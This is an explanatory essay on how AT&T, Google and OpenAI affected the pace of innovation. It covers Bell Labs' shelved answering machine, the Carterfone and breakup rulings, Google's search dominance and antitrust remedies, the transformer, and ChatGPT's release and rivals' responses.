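In early 1935, Clarence Hickman, a Bell Labs engineer, had a machine about six feet tall in his office. When he was out, it answered his telephone, beeped and recorded the caller's message on magnetic tape, as the law professor Tim Wu recounts in a column for Communications of the ACM. Bell Labs had begun funding research on magnetic recording in 1930. Hickman started with the telegraphone, an existing machine that recorded sound on steel wire. In a 1978 letter reproduced in Brady's *Clarence Hickman #2*, he recalled that the wire had to run at about six feet per second. He replaced it with a thin tape and cut the speed to about nine inches per second.

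The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the Bell archives and published the story in 1993. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004), which draws closely on Clark's article, reports that the answering machine passed internal tests and small outside trials in 1934, but that managers then gave up on selling it. Company memoranda warned that people would not negotiate business by telephone if someone might record them, and would stop discussing anything illegal or immoral on it. Wu says one estimate put obscene or ethically dubious calls at about two-thirds of the total. AT&T also wanted to keep devices it did not control off its lines, and knew that entering new markets could bring more antitrust trouble.

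Wu writes that AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research on magnetic tape. Saunders and Levine say only that AT&T dropped commercial development, which is better supported. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future*, an extract from Wu's book, quotes Clark as saying that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged other companies from doing so.

AT&T could not stop others from developing tape recording. The German company AEG showed a tape recorder in Berlin in 1935. American firms used government money to develop magnetic recorders for the armed forces during the Second World War, and learned more from captured German machines afterwards. AT&T's decision therefore seems to have delayed tape recorders by roughly ten years for American buyers and by very little for the rest of the world.

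Wu points out that answering machines did not sell widely until the 1980s, almost 50 years after Hickman built his. The decision of the 1930s can explain only part of that delay, because magnetic answering machines went on sale in the United States in 1953. For years they were expensive, and AT&T's rules made it hard to connect one to a telephone line.

### What customers could attach

From 1913 AT&T's tariff, the published terms of its service, banned customers from attaching any equipment the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T applied the ban even to the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing (History of Computer Communications, *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*). The maker complained to the FCC in 1948, but the FCC sided with AT&T. By the time the case reached court, some distributors had stopped selling the cup (*Hush-A-Phone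 Corporation v. United States*, 1956). In November 1956 a federal appeals court overruled the FCC, reasoning that callers could get much the same effect by cupping a hand round the mouthpiece.

AT&T then allowed the Hush-A-Phone and rewrote its tariff narrowly. Companies could connect another maker's modem (a device that sends computer data over telephone lines) to a line they leased for their own use, but not to the ordinary dialled network, where most people would have used one.

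Thomas Carter, an inventor in Texas, had been selling the Carterfone since 1959. It linked a telephone to a two-way radio, so that someone on an oil rig could talk to an office in town. The user put the telephone handset in a cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the person on the telephone spoke. Carter had sold about 3,500 by 1966, even though AT&T told customers they could lose their telephone service for using one. He filed an antitrust suit in 1965, and the court referred the tariff question to the FCC.

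AT&T argued that because it was responsible for the whole network, it needed control of every part. It also said that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their equipment obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments. AT&T could publish technical standards and ban harmful devices, but its tariff banned harmless ones too, while AT&T connected similar equipment of its own. The FCC struck down the tariff and ruled that it had been unlawful from the start.

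People inside the company and the government also made a difference. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, the FCC official in charge demanded that AT&T explain exactly how the network would be harmed before he would support a ban. H. I. Romnes, who became AT&T's chairman in 1967, welcomed the prospect of many kinds of equipment on the network and worried mainly about who would maintain it. His predecessors could presumably have taken the same view.

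After the ruling, AT&T's next tariff still required the dialling part of the equipment to come from the telephone company, as the FCC noted when it reviewed the new terms. Customers also had to put a Bell-supplied connecting unit between the line and a rival's modem. An FCC registration scheme finally let people plug approved equipment from any maker straight into the wall in the late 1970s, almost 30 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint.

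### Packet switching and other disputed delays

In the 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, proposed a network that would cut messages into small blocks, send each by whatever route was open, and reassemble them at the other end. A telephone call, by contrast, reserved a circuit for as long as it lasted. Baran's network could survive the loss of many of its parts. He spent years trying to persuade AT&T. In an interview quoted in Wu's column, he said its attitude was that "they knew everything and nobody outside the Bell System knew anything".

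This account comes only from the man who was turned down, but AT&T did not, in fact, build the network. Donald Davies, a British computer scientist, independently had the same idea in 1965, and in 1969 the US Defense Department's research agency began running a packet network, the ARPANET, over lines it leased from AT&T. AT&T's doubts may have delayed packet switching by a few years, and they certainly kept the company from leading its development.

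Wu also lists mobile telephones, fibre optics and fax machines among the technologies that AT&T suppressed or was slow to market. Saunders and Levine say AT&T suppressed wireless telephony for over four decades, citing a 1926 agreement that gave it exclusive rights to other companies' two-way radio patents. But Bell engineers outlined the cellular telephone in 1947, and the FCC was partly responsible for the delay because it took decades to make available enough of the radio frequencies AT&T needed.

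Bell Labs' inventions are a poor guide to how much power AT&T had over a technology. AT&T kept the Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone, neither of which it had invented, from many customers because the devices were useless without its network. But it could not keep tape recorders out of Germany, even though it had invented an excellent one. Its power came from its patents and its control of the network, and two antitrust cases each removed one of these and left the other largely intact.

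### Free patents in 1956

In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three competing companies. The Defense Department lobbied hard against this because it relied on Bell, and the case ended in January 1956 with a milder consent decree that let AT&T keep Western Electric. AT&T had to stay out of any business other than telecommunications and license all its existing patents free of charge. There were 7,820 of them, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents in force.

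Watzinger and colleagues wanted to know whether free patents led other people to invent more. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited each Bell patent, because inventors must cite earlier work they build on. They then compared it with patents that had nothing to do with Bell but came from the same year and technical field and had attracted the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The effect is a difference between two differences:

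effect = (change in citations to Bell patents) − (change in citations to matched patents)

In the 2017 working paper, citations by other companies rose by 17 per cent in the first five years, or about 1,000 extra citations. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies, which could probably already negotiate licences. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the resulting patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. In the published article, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again find a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

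The government had brought the case to open up the telephone equipment market, but the decree had no measurable effect there. Start-ups could use Bell's free patents to make radios or industrial instruments and sell them to anyone, but they had almost no customers for telephone equipment. Telephone exchanges had to be sold to telephone companies, and the Bell operating companies bought from Western Electric, which made over 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment. Start-ups couldn't sell telephones directly to households either, because the tariff banned their use. That left the independent telephone companies, which had about 15 per cent of local facilities, and the largest of those had its own manufacturer.

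About 58 per cent of Bell's patents had their main use outside telecommunications, so the decree helped many industries that nobody had been thinking about. But it also barred AT&T from ever competing in those industries. AT&T had not been active there before, but it might have entered, so some inventors may have responded to the ban as well as to the free patents.

### The breakup of 1984

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, this time over AT&T's refusal to connect rivals' long-distance services and equipment to its local networks. AT&T agreed to a settlement in January 1982, and two years later the local networks became seven independent companies. They had to treat all long-distance carriers equally and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and its long-distance business. The new local companies could choose their suppliers, and Western Electric's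 share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares 232 narrow technical fields in which Bell received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 neighbouring fields in which it did not, using patents by inventors living in the United States. Patenting followed similar trends in both groups before the settlement, then rose faster in Bell's fields. The second column below gives the change from 1982 to 1990 relative to the comparison group, and the third gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range within which the true figure probably lies.

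| What they counted | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patents in Bell's fields, all inventors | +19.0% | 7.0 to 31.1 |
| The same, leaving out Bell's own patents | +20.8% | 7.7 to 34.0 |
| All inventors, leaving out software and data patents | +16.1% | 2.4 to 29.8 |
| Patents by Bell and its successor companies | −23.9% | −32.8 to −14.9 |
| Highly cited patents by Bell and its successors | +37.1% | 29.9 to 44.5 |
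| Technical approaches with at least one patent a year | +7.0% | 1.2 to 12.8 |

The first row amounts to 14.2 extra patents a year in each of 75 groups of fields, or 1,065 a year in total, about 2.6 per cent of all patents granted to American inventors. Unlike in 1956, most of the increase came from companies that already held patents, and about half came from companies already working in the same area. Established equipment makers knew how to compete with Western Electric but had lacked a way to reach its customers.

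Other changes came at around the same time, including software patents from 1981, which the third row deals with, and a new patent appeals court in 1982. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that telecommunications companies unconnected with Bell raised their research spending from about 4 to about 6 per cent of sales, so they weren't just filing more patents on the same work. It is harder to rule out that demand for telephone technology would have grown faster than demand for neighbouring technologies anyway, as people bought fax machines and computers.

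The table's estimates for Bell's own patents are less certain, because there was only one Bell System to study. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell with a weighted average of other companies whose patent counts had followed Bell's until 1981. For total patents, the weights were 49 per cent IBM, 40 per cent Kodak and 11 per cent General Electric. Kodak was spending heavily on electronics in the 1980s, so part of Bell's apparent decline could be due to growth at Kodak. The rise in Bell's highly cited patents is easier to believe, since many people had expected the breakup to ruin Bell Labs and there is no sign of that in the data.

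One explanation for the rise is that a monopolist has little reason to replace a product it already sells, while a company facing competitors has to. Watzinger and Schnitzer give Hickman's answering machine as an example, but it fits only loosely, because AT&T was afraid of losing calls and had no older answering machine to protect.

In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), the same two economists write that a breakup can be enormously expensive and makes sense only if the benefits are large and cheaper measures won't work. Regulators had spent decades trying cheaper measures with AT&T, including the free patents of 1956 and the Carterfone ruling.

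These figures stop in 1990, when Bell Labs was still doing well. In 1996 AT&T spun off most of it, along with the equipment business, as Lucent, which nearly collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended a few years later. By 2008 its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, was withdrawing from basic physics. Bad management and a bad market partly explain this, but the breakup had also ended the arrangement under which captive telephone customers paid for research with no obvious use. A full account of the breakup's harm would include the discoveries that nobody made because of it, which patent counts do not measure.

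## Google: web search and the transformer

Google, like AT&T, paid for ambitious research with money from a business that had few serious rivals. It has been the usual way to search the web for more than twenty years. In 2017 eight of its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and almost every other leading AI model, but Google never controlled the transformer the way it has controlled search.

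### Ranking pages by their links

In the mid-1990s search engines ranked web pages largely by how often they contained the words a user typed, so site owners could climb the rankings by repeating popular words. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, doctoral students at Stanford, used links instead. Their method, PageRank, treats a link as a vote for the page it points to, and a vote from a high-scoring page counts for more. In the version they published in 1998, the score of page A is

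PR(A) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C is the number of links on each of those pages, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. Every score depends on other scores, so the computer starts with a guess and recalculates until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The scores settle at 1.16 for A, 0.64 for B and 1.19 for C. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores higher because it gets the whole vote of C, the highest-scoring page, while B gets only half of A's vote.

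Other people had similar ideas at almost the same time. Page filed his first patent application in January 1997. Less than a month later Robin Li, an engineer at a subsidiary of Dow Jones, applied for a patent on the method behind RankDex, a search engine that ranked pages by the links pointing to them and the wording of those links. In January 1998 Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, presented HITS, a method he had developed at an IBM laboratory in California. It gave each page two scores, one as an authority and one as a hub. A page was a good authority if good hubs linked to it, and a good hub if it linked to good authorities. HITS calculated these scores after each search, for a few thousand related pages. PageRank scored the whole web in advance, which made it more practical for a service with millions of users.

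Ranking by links would therefore have arrived within a year or so without Google, but fewer people thought a search engine was worth building a company around. The big web portals wanted visitors to stay and look at advertisements, and a good search engine sent them elsewhere. Excite, one of those portals, reportedly declined to buy Google for less than $1 million in 1999. In 2000, Yahoo hired Google to supply its search results, which introduced Yahoo's users to a future rival.

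China gives some idea of what might have happened without Google. Li co-founded Baidu there in 2000, and it was already the country's leading search engine when Google moved its Chinese service to Hong Kong in 2010. Like Google, Baidu sold advertising by auction and became dominant, though government censorship and interference with Google's service helped it. Another company would probably have taken Google's place elsewhere within a few years.

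### How Google kept about 90 per cent of searches

The idea behind Google's main source of income also came from another company. GoTo.com, later renamed Overture, began auctioning places in search results in 1998 and charged advertisers only when a user clicked. Google adopted a similar auction in 2002, but it ranked each advertisement by the bid multiplied by the chance of a click. An advertiser who bids $1 and gets one click in every 100 views brings in $10 per 1,000 views. One who bids 40 cents and gets four clicks in every 100 views brings in $16, so Google ranks that advertisement higher. Overture sued over its patent, and in 2004 Google settled with Yahoo, which had bought Overture, for 2.7 million Google shares.

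Google shares part of this income with Apple, Samsung, phone carriers and browser makers, which in return make Google their default search engine. These payments totalled more than $26 billion in 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. In an earlier ruling in the same case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google handled 80 per cent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020, when its share on mobile devices was almost 95 per cent.

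With 90 per cent of searches, Google gets

0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9

times as many as all its rivals combined, and on mobile devices the figure is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The gap matters because search engines learn from what people type and click. Google uses this information to choose which sites to visit, reorder its results and keep them up to date. A rival with far fewer users sees unusual questions too rarely to learn much from them.

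Google says people use it because it is better, and the evidence is mixed. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, about 80 per cent of searches go to Bing, although Edge users may also be the people least interested in changing their settings. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with American desktop users in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025). When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Many people whose default the researchers had changed also never changed it back. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's share would rise by about 15 percentage points if users knew how good it was and paid attention to their settings, which would still leave Google far ahead.

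### Why the court did not break up Google

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Mehta ruled that it had broken antitrust law, because its exclusive contracts had closed the best routes by which other search engines could reach users. He decided what to do about it in September 2025:

| Measure | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban exclusive contracts | Yes, including for Google's AI products, and no payment may depend on placement for more than a year | Exclusive contracts had shut rivals out |
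| Make Google share search data | Yes, but less than the enforcers wanted, and no advertising data | The contracts had given Google far more data than its rivals |
| Make Google supply rivals with results and advertisements | Yes, mostly on ordinary commercial terms | Rivals need time to build their own |
| Make Google sell the Chrome browser | No | Google had not used Chrome to impose an illegal restraint |
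| Make Google sell the Android phone system if competition had not recovered after five years | No | Nobody had shown that a sale was feasible |
| Ban payments for default placement | Not for now | The ban might hurt phone makers, browsers and consumers |

The order lasts six years. The law required Mehta to find a clearer causal link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance to order a breakup than to ban the contracts. After two trials, he could not attribute enough of that dominance to the contracts, because Google also had better results, steady innovation and a strong brand. Anyone trying to work out what would have happened without a company's actions faces the same difficulty, and in this case the uncertainty favoured Google.

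The practical case for selling Chrome was also weak. The browser accounts for a fifth of American searches, but the government's own expert, the economist Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would move only 7 per cent of the market to rivals. More than 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the browser depends on Google's engineers and data centres.

A ban on payments could have caused a larger shift. Chipty estimated a possible shift of 31 per cent, which Mehta considered too speculative. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Apple would have to keep Google as its default because it was still the best choice for customers. Google would then keep the searches from Apple's users without paying Apple for them. Mozilla feared that losing income from Google could put its Firefox browser out of business. Mehta conceded that the payments would continue to discourage phone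 and browser makers from switching, and he said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

AI chatbots made Mehta more willing to wait. No witness at the first trial had described them as a near-term threat to search, but by 2025 tens of millions of people were using them to find information, and their developers had access to hundreds of billions of dollars. Still, he found that AI had not yet changed the search market. Microsoft had improved Bing with AI without gaining market share, and Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine on AI, had closed. His hope that chatbots would restore competition therefore rested mostly on the money going into them.

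Like the 1956 consent decree that opened AT&T's patents to other companies, the order helps rivals without ending the company's hold on its customers. Google's rivals will get some of its data, but Google can still outbid them to be the default search engine. Using Bing's records, Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Microsoft Google's click data would change market share little. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users might benefit more from the data. OpenAI could be among the recipients, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*, citing Reuters.

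Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states want the appeals court to ban Google's payments for default status. Otherwise, they argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. In *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*, Koenig (2026) reports that several rivals and academics support the states and argue that the present remedies leave Google able to dominate AI as well as search.

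The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The remedies are taking a long time to prepare, and Mehta complained about this at a hearing on 30 October (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The case is in its seventh year, and the losing side can still ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

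### What people write for the web, and who earns from it

Anyone who wants readers from Google has a reason to write what it ranks highly. Demand Media, a Californian company, used software to find phrases that people searched for and advertisers would pay for, then paid freelancers about $15 an article to write pages to match. By 2009 it was publishing around 4,000 articles and videos a day. In 2011 Google changed its ranking to demote low-quality pages, and said the change noticeably affected almost 12 per cent of American searches. Demand Media's traffic and share price fell sharply.

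Much of this would have happened under any dominant search engine. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches over a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to have more links that earned the site a commission, and showed signs of poorer writing. The pattern was similar on Bing and DuckDuckGo.

South Korea's experience suggests that a different company could have taken the web in another direction. Naver, the leading Korean search engine, sent users mostly to blogs, forums and a question-and-answer service on its own site, and for years Google could not search much of that material. Many Koreans therefore wrote online within one company's service. In its early years, Google sent people to independent sites, and from 2003 it also sold advertising on them, which let small publishers earn money without a sales staff.

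Google closed its news service in Spain in December 2014 over a law that would have made it pay for extracts, which let economists measure how much the service had helped publishers. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal found that people who had used the service then read about 20 per cent less news overall and viewed 10 per cent fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers suffered most of the loss, while the total traffic of large ones hardly changed. Google News had therefore been bringing readers to small publishers, even if it also took advertising revenue from them.

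Courts are now considering how much Google took. In April 2025 another federal judge ruled that the company had illegally monopolised two markets for the technology that places advertisements on publishers' sites. Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Gets Gannett, Daily Mail Ad Tech Trial Delayed* that Gannett and the Daily Mail are suing over the same business and that their trial has moved to October 2027.

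### Fewer clicks from AI answers

In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary links. The answers draw on other people's websites, but a reader who is satisfied with the answer doesn't need to visit those sites.

The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary link on 8 per cent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source in the summary on 1 per cent of visits. But Google shows summaries mostly for questions, which may have attracted fewer clicks anyway, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the summaries.

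A study of Wikipedia by Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan (2026) deals with this problem better. They compared English articles with the same articles in languages where Google had not yet introduced the summaries, and estimated that the summaries cut daily traffic to the English versions by about 15 per cent.

News sites report larger losses. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute at Oxford published figures from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 per cent worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38 per cent in the United States. Not all of the fall is due to AI answers, because the earlier month included an American presidential election and some people had moved to chatbots. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites had been relatively stable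 over the year, but she gave no figures. Both could be true if news sites lost visits to other kinds of site.

Publishers can't easily keep their work out of AI Overviews, because Google gathers the material with its ordinary search crawler, and a site that blocks the crawler disappears from search. The enforcers asked Mehta to give publishers more control over how Google uses their work, but he declined because the request had nothing to do with the illegal contracts. Britain's competition regulator proposed giving publishers similar control in January 2026. Other companies' chatbots also answer questions directly, so publishers would have lost some readers whatever Google did. But they can block those chatbots' crawlers without losing most of their search traffic.

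### What the transformer changed

Until 2017 the best programs for translating text were mostly recurrent neural networks. These processed a sentence one word at a time, carrying forward a summary of the earlier words. Each step had to wait for the one before, so extra chips did little to speed up training, and the summary tended to lose details from long passages. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention, which let a translation program use every word of the original, giving more weight to those most relevant to the next word of the translation.

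The Google researchers removed the recurrent part and relied on attention, as the title of their paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, suggests. For each word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers. The query represents what the word is looking for, the key represents what it can be matched on, and the value is the information it passes to other words. The network combines them as follows:

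Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ ÷ √*d*) *V*

The matrix *QK*ᵀ contains a score for every query paired with every key. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large, and softmax turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 100 per cent.

In the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it got tired", "it" might score 3 against "dog", 2 against "tired" and 1 against "ball" after the division. If we ignore the other words, softmax turns these scores into weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the network's new representation of "it" consists mostly of information about the dog. A transformer repeats this calculation many times, and learns from its training text which words should score highly against which others.

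The main gain was speed. A recurrent network needs 1,000 steps, one after another, to read 1,000 words. A transformer layer compares all 1 million pairs of those words, which takes more arithmetic, but it can make the comparisons at the same time. Graphics chips are good at this kind of work, and the team trained its best translation model on eight of them in three and a half days. Other researchers then found that they could keep improving transformers by making them bigger and training them on more text, and that the same design worked on images and proteins.

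### Whether someone else would have found it

Most of the transformer's parts already existed. In 2015, Facebook researchers built a network that answered questions by applying attention repeatedly to stored sentences. In 2016, another Google team used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence followed from another. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Facebook published a translation system that kept attention but replaced recurrence with convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, so that it could train faster. Graphics chips had become cheap and powerful, and researchers could see that recurrent networks used them badly. Lemley says that sudden changes in supply like this lead inventors to converge.

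Nobody outside Google is known to have been close to publishing the same design, and Facebook's team had chosen a different one. Still, at least two rich companies were working on the same problem, so a similar design would probably have appeared within a year or two, though a different one might have appeared instead. Since 2023 researchers have built recurrent models that train in parallel and rival transformers of similar size on some tasks. Google may therefore have had more effect on which design the industry adopted than on how soon companies could train large models.

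### Publishing the design and holding back the chatbots

Google released the transformer's code as well as the paper. It obtained an American patent on the design in 2019 but is not known to have enforced it against a rival AI developer. Nobody was forcing Google to publish, unlike AT&T, which had shared the transistor while the government was suing it. Google did have reasons to publish, because its researchers wanted credit for their work and could easily find jobs elsewhere, and it gained from other people's published work. But it could have kept more to itself, and in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that its AI laboratory, DeepMind, was delaying some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its position.

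OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model in June 2018. Google released BERT, a transformer for understanding text, that October and was using it in search a year later. Google was more cautious with conversational models. It described one called Meena in 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but opened neither to the public at the time, citing the risk of harmful or false answers. Such answers would have been more embarrassing for a company that people relied on for facts than for a start-up, and a chatbot also had no obvious place for search advertisements. Google launched a public chatbot only in 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular.

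Google also lost staff because of its caution. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors, and Daniel De Freitas, who had led work on Meena, left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. By 2023 all eight inventors had left, most of them to start companies. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 as part of a licensing deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, use the transformer to show how quickly knowledge spreads. They write that OpenAI used it to overtake Google and "hold the frontier in generative AI". OpenAI did use it to overtake Google, but Google has since been within a few months of OpenAI. Google's publication of the design also explains only part of how OpenAI got ahead. Google could still have been first with a popular chatbot, since it had its own chatbot, Meena, almost three years before OpenAI released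 ChatGPT.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI products have few of the network effects that protect a market leader. Search had strong ones, because Google's many users gave it the data to improve its results, and its contracts kept those users coming. Competitors could not get that data or those contracts from a published paper, but once the transformer was public, OpenAI could use it too.

Search may still give Google some control over AI. Many chatbots use a search engine before they answer, a practice called grounding, and few companies have a large enough index of the web to support this. Mehta wrote that the remedies were partly meant to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to generative AI.

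## OpenAI: whether ChatGPT sped up AI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, largely to pay for computing power. It opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Google had invented the transformer and had far more money, but within weeks its managers were moving staff between teams to respond. One person estimated that the release will make advanced AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, and another estimated two to four months. Others credit or blame OpenAI for a longer speed-up that began with its earlier models.

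### The bet on size

OpenAI's most unusual decision was to spend heavily on making language models bigger. Its first GPT model, in June 2018, had 117 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. With almost the same design, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in February 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI explained in January 2020 why they expected this to work. They trained models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next word of a text. The error fell along a smooth curve:

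error ∝ (computing power used in training)^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power multiplies a model's prediction error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. A hundred times the power cuts it by 21 per cent. A company could forecast these small gains before it spent the money, and models with lower error also developed useful abilities. GPT-3 could translate a sentence or answer a question after seeing a few examples, although nobody had trained it for those tasks.

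Other companies were also building larger models. Researchers at Baidu had reported similar curves in December 2017. Nvidia built a model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, Google built one with 11 billion later that year, and Microsoft built one with 17 billion in February 2020. The largest model had grown about elevenfold in the year after GPT-2, and another year at that pace would have produced a model of GPT-3's size in early 2021, about nine months late. The delay would probably have been longer, because some of these companies were reacting to GPT-2 and each tenfold increase costs more than the last. Without OpenAI, a delay of one to three years seems a fair guess. Some of its critics have guessed that it would have taken three to seven years for anyone to build something like ChatGPT, but the upper end is hard to believe because three rich companies were already scaling up.

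Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced GPT-3 and eight similar models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Google's DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta shared a model as good as GPT-3, OPT-175B, after 23 months. Cottier found that access to computing power was a significant barrier for followers, while open-source tools and the publicity around GPT-3 helped them. Because DeepMind had seen GPT-3 succeed, the seven-month gap measures OpenAI's lead but doesn't show whether DeepMind would have built Gopher so soon without GPT-3.

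David Manheim's *How OpenAI - and Sam Altman - Fumbled the Biggest Tech Lead in History* overstates OpenAI's lead when it says the company was "effectively alone" in large language models through 2021. Huawei, Naver and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all announced models of about GPT-3's size that year. OpenAI looked alone from outside because DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021. Manheim is more convincing when he says that much of the know-how was in a few people's heads, and that OpenAI lost control of it when some of them left to found Anthropic.

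### What rivals had in November 2022

GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it, so it might answer a question with more questions. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version that followed instructions. First, people wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Then they ranked several of the model's own answers, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. Researchers call the ranking and scoring steps reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, using conversations.

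By then several other companies had chatbots or the models to build one:

| Model | Company | Trained or announced | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | Never |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Never |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | Small tests from August 2022; as Bard from March 2023 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Spring 2022 | March 2023 |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | August 2022 | August 2022, in the United States |
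| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | Never |
| Character.AI | Former Google staff | September 2022 | September 2022 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Early 2022 (the model underneath) | November 2022 |

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so Claude is weak evidence of what others would have built without OpenAI. The same is partly true of Sparrow. DeepMind trained it with human feedback under Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on the method.

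Two of these chatbots were open to the public before ChatGPT, and neither set off a race. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, mostly for fun. BlenderBot 3 made headlines for rude remarks about Meta's own chief executive. In November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it confidently produced nonsense. ChatGPT was free, useful for work and much less likely to embarrass its maker, and no rival offered that combination.

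The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's managers had ordered staff in mid-November 2022 to release ChatGPT, partly because they feared a rival would launch a chatbot before GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, was ready. Staff put ChatGPT online 13 days later. OpenAI had planned to wait for GPT-4 and could have done so.

At the Dreamforce conference in October 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google's chatbot had still had too many problems, but that the company would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line" (NDTV). If so, ChatGPT hardly changed Google's launch date, because Google opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. But his account fits badly with what Google told its staff at the time. *'It's Super Important We Get This Right'* (Bienasz) reported on a company meeting in December 2022, after which nobody expected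 Google to release a rival right away. Without ChatGPT, Google might well have waited another six months or a year, though Anthropic or OpenAI itself would probably have released a chatbot before then.

### Code red, and the money that followed

City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* recalls a *New York Times* report that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had redirected several teams. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, according to Bove's *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Google had told its AI teams to prioritize a response, and that some employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched". Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing the day after Bard's announcement. Baidu launched one in March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude.

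Some of this was under way before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the model behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in August 2022. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks about further investment. Microsoft announced the new investment, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023. ChatGPT didn't start those talks, though it may have increased the amount or sped up the deal.

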